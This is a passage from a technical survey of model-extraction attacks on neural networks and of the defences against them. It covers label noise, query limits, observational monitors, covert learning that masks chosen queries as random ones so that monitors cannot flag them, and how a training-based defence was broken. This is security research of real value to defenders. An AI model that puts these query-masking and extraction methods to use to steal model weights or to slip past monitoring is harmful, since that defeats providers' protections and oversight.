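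The same limits apply to yes-or-no answers. According to *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), a defence that randomly changes labels increases the number of queries by only a logarithmic factor. For example, if 30% of answers are wrong at random, a majority vote over 144 repeats of each query is enough to get all 1,000 labels right with 99% probability, while honest users who ask once get the wrong answer 30% of the time.

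Cryptography can provide a proof, but only against exact copying. In their 2020 paper, Carlini and colleagues point out that cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that resist chosen inputs, whereas nobody designs neural networks for this purpose. A provider could borrow from ciphers by returning

F(x) + τfₛ(x),

where fₛ is a pseudorandom function with values 1 and −1. Even an attacker who knows F could not predict noticeably more than half of new answers to within less than τ, because such predictions would reveal fₛ. But a copy of F alone is wrong by only τ, which is as close to F as the answers that users receive.

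### Limits on queries

A limit on queries can also prevent exact copying. A network with 784 inputs and 128 hidden units has about 100,000 weights. If the weights are random 16-bit numbers and each answer has 16 bits, an attacker needs at least about 100,000 answers to determine the weights, because fewer would not contain enough information. If each answer is one of ten labels, the minimum is about 480,000. These bounds hold even for an attacker with unlimited computing time.

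A limit of 100,000 queries would block many legitimate automated uses, since someone who classifies one picture per second reaches it in 28 hours. The attacks on networks of this size used 1.2 to 3 million queries, and three million queries take five weeks at one per second. *Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) reports between 0.65 and 12 million queries for attacks on undefended networks with two to eight hidden layers. A limit below these figures might stop the current attacks, even without a proof, but it would have to apply to the combined queries of all cooperating accounts over the whole life of the model.

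The known lower bounds for approximate copies are much weaker. The narrow bump requires only about 3,400 queries even at a tolerance of 10⁻¹², and a trained network need not resemble this worst case. Jagielski and colleagues trained their copies of a large image classifier with about 140,000 queries.

*OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control, derives a limit from learning theory. To prevent copying with error ε and failure probability δ, the number of answers must stay below

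c·(D + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where D measures the complexity of the model and c is a constant. This is a necessary condition, because with more random examples an attacker with unlimited computing time could learn the function. It doesn't guarantee safety below the limit. For D = 100,000 and ε = 0.01 the formula gives about a billion times c, while an attacker who chooses the inputs may need only a few million.

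### Monitoring that cannot recognise an attacker

An attacker who measures slopes sends hundreds of nearly identical inputs, which should be easy to notice. An observational defence looks for such patterns in the distribution of a client's queries and decides whether to keep answering. It is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops attackers before they can copy the model.

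In principle, such a defence could be provably secure. If it accepted only clients who learn no more than they would from random examples, copying the model would be as hard as learning it from random examples. But *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) shows that a learner can disguise chosen queries as random ones.

Their method relies on a problem called learning parity with noise, which involves a secret string of bits, s. Each example consists of a random string a and a bit that indicates whether a and s share a 1 in an odd number of positions, but this bit is occasionally flipped. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can find s or even tell these examples from random bits.

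Suppose the model computes a parity of the same kind, with its own secret string k of n bits, and its answers are occasionally wrong. The learner wants the answer at a string q, which might contain a single one in order to reveal one bit of k. It proceeds as follows:

1. It queries n random strings.
2. It adds up a secret selection of these strings, bit by bit modulo 2, and flips a few bits of the sum at random. The result is a mask.
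3. It adds q to the mask and queries the result.

Each bit of the mask is an example of learning parity with noise, with the secret selection as s, so the masked query looks like a random string to any efficient observer. The learner knows which strings it selected and subtracts their answers from the final one. This leaves the answer at q, unless the flipped bits or wrong answers changed it. If k, the selection, the flipped bits and the wrong answers each affect about one position in √n, the result is correct about 51% of the time. The learner repeats the procedure with fresh masks and takes a majority vote.

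Canetti and Karchmer extend the method to decision trees, which classify an input by checking one bit at a time. They mask the queries of the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, assuming that learning parity with noise is hard even for algorithms that run in somewhat more than polynomial time. An observer who sees all the queries and answers learns nothing beyond what random examples would reveal. This protection is useful only if decision trees are hard to learn from random examples.

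Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) uses this to prove that, under the same kind of assumption, no efficient observational defence that satisfies a basic form of completeness can be sound for models that polynomial-size decision trees can compute. This is because the defence has to accept honest clients who send random inputs. If it rejected covert learners noticeably more often, we could use it to distinguish their masked queries from random strings, which the assumption rules out.

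The theorem is about decision trees on bits, but it has consequences for some ReLU networks. Take a leaf of the tree that outputs yes after m conditions on the input bits. Write each condition as a number that is 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise, and let

σ(sum of the m conditions − (m − 1))

be a hidden unit. It outputs 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of these units over all the yes leaves computes the tree. So if a service accepts only bits, no efficient observational defence of this kind can protect every one-hidden-layer ReLU network of polynomial size.

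A similar argument works for Gaussian inputs and two hidden layers. The first layer converts each coordinate to a bit with an extremely steep ramp, and the attacker draws Gaussian vectors whose signs match the masked queries. The theorem does not settle the case of one hidden layer and real inputs. The known algorithms for that case make queries with recognizable patterns. For instance, Liu's algorithm queries pairs of points that differ in only a few coordinates.

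### Forcing users towards random inputs

Suppose a provider could ensure that nobody learned more than random examples reveal. Whether this would protect the network depends on its weights. It would not protect networks with positive outer weights and no biases under Gaussian inputs, because the October 2026 algorithms learn them from random examples in polynomial time. The question is open for networks with outer weights of mixed signs and no biases when the answers are exact.

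The lattice argument of Li and colleagues gives the strongest protection for one hidden layer, and a provider can easily add the slight noise it requires. But the argument covers only networks that compute a rapidly oscillating wave in a hidden direction, so it doesn't show that a network trained to recognise digits is hard to learn. There is reason to doubt that such a network is hard to learn, because the provider has already trained a good one from ordinary examples. An attacker with enough labelled images can try the same training procedure on the model's answers.

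Users also want answers for their own inputs, which are not Gaussian vectors. A service for photographs would have to restrict queries to something like the distribution of photographs, and the hardness proofs for Gaussian inputs do not cover that distribution.

### Training networks to resist measurement

Kurian and Aysu tried to protect the weights without changing the answers or restricting users. During training, they added a penalty for differences between the weight vectors of units in the same layer. They expected similar units to switch together, so that an attacker would measure only their combined effect. The trained networks ran at the usual speed, and accuracy on handwritten digits changed by between −0.92 and +0.83 percentage points. Attacks that took between 14 minutes and four hours on undefended networks did not succeed on the defended ones within the 48-hour limit.

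They also estimated the attacker's chance of separating the two least similar units with a random input. In one network, the defence reduced it from 0.74 to 0.0017. Even then, a random input succeeds about once in 600 tries, which is no obstacle to an attacker who makes millions of queries. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that attacks remain polynomial and that the defence does not improve theoretical security.

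Wu, Liu and colleagues showed in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (November 2026) that the defence had exploited a flaw in the attack software. Similar units rarely switched together. On six defended networks, none of about 1.6 million probes with a step of 10^(−4.5) crossed two creases in the first layer. The attack failed later, when it grouped its measurements by unit. It assigned two measurements to the same unit if about ten of 784 rescaled weights agreed, even if the rest were quite different. In a layer of 64 similar units, this rule put the measurements from all 64 into one group.

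Wu and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares all the weights and the bias under a single scale factor. In all six networks, recovery of the first-layer weight vectors, up to scale and sign, rose from 0% to 100%, with relative errors of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. They tested only this layer, but it is the one the defence was meant to protect.

These networks had two or more hidden layers, so Chen and colleagues' theorem does not cover them. For one hidden layer, the theorem rules out any defence that only changes the weights within fixed bounds, because it holds no matter how similar the units are.
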